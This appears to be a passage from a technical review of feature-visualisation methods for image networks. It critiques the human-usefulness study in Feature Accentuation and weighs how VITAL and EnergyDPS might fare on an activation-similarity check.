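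*Feature Accentuation* also tests whether accentuated images help people. Participants saw a photograph that excites a unit strongly but differs from its top-activating images, then chose which of two similar photographs also excited the unit strongly. They were right 50.3% of the time with no explanation, 55.9% with top-activating images and 58.4% with accentuated images. The paper reports a significant benefit ($p$ = 0.021), but this is hard to reconcile with the standard error of about five points it gives for each figure. Accentuated images gave the best results for 22 units, no explanation for 17 and top-activating images for 14. This is at most weak evidence that passing the check makes a picture more useful.

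Neither the VITAL paper nor the EnergyDPS paper, whose newer methods were described earlier, reports a result for the check. The closest evidence for VITAL comes from Görgün and colleagues, who plotted the activations that photographs of five dog breeds caused in one late layer of several networks. The photographs formed five clusters. VITAL's images fell near the centres of the right clusters, while ordinary Fourier images for ResNet-50 collapsed onto a single point far from any photograph. However, the check is easy to pass in a late layer, since even the 2017 pictures became more similar to photographs towards the end of Inception V1.

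VITAL also adjusts its images to reproduce the activations of real photographs, so a good score on the similarity check would partly reflect how well that adjustment had worked. VITAL could still score poorly, because it matches the values in each channel regardless of position, while the check compares them position by position. A fairer test would match activations in some layers and measure similarity only in the others.

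In the EnergyDPS paper, Zhou and colleagues argue that activation maximisation tends to produce "super-stimuli", images that excite a unit strongly but are very unlike typical photographs. This agrees with what the check found in Inception V1. Their own evaluation measures something else. Besides the human ratings, it used two automated scores of image quality, neither of which depends on how the network under study processes the images. On 100 latents, EnergyDPS clearly beat MACO and DiffExplainer on one score. On the other, it beat MACO but only barely beat DiffExplainer.

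EnergyDPS would probably do well on the check, because its diffusion model generates images that resemble photographs. But if most of the grass in that model's training images had cows on it, the model might well add a cow to the image for the unit that detects grass.
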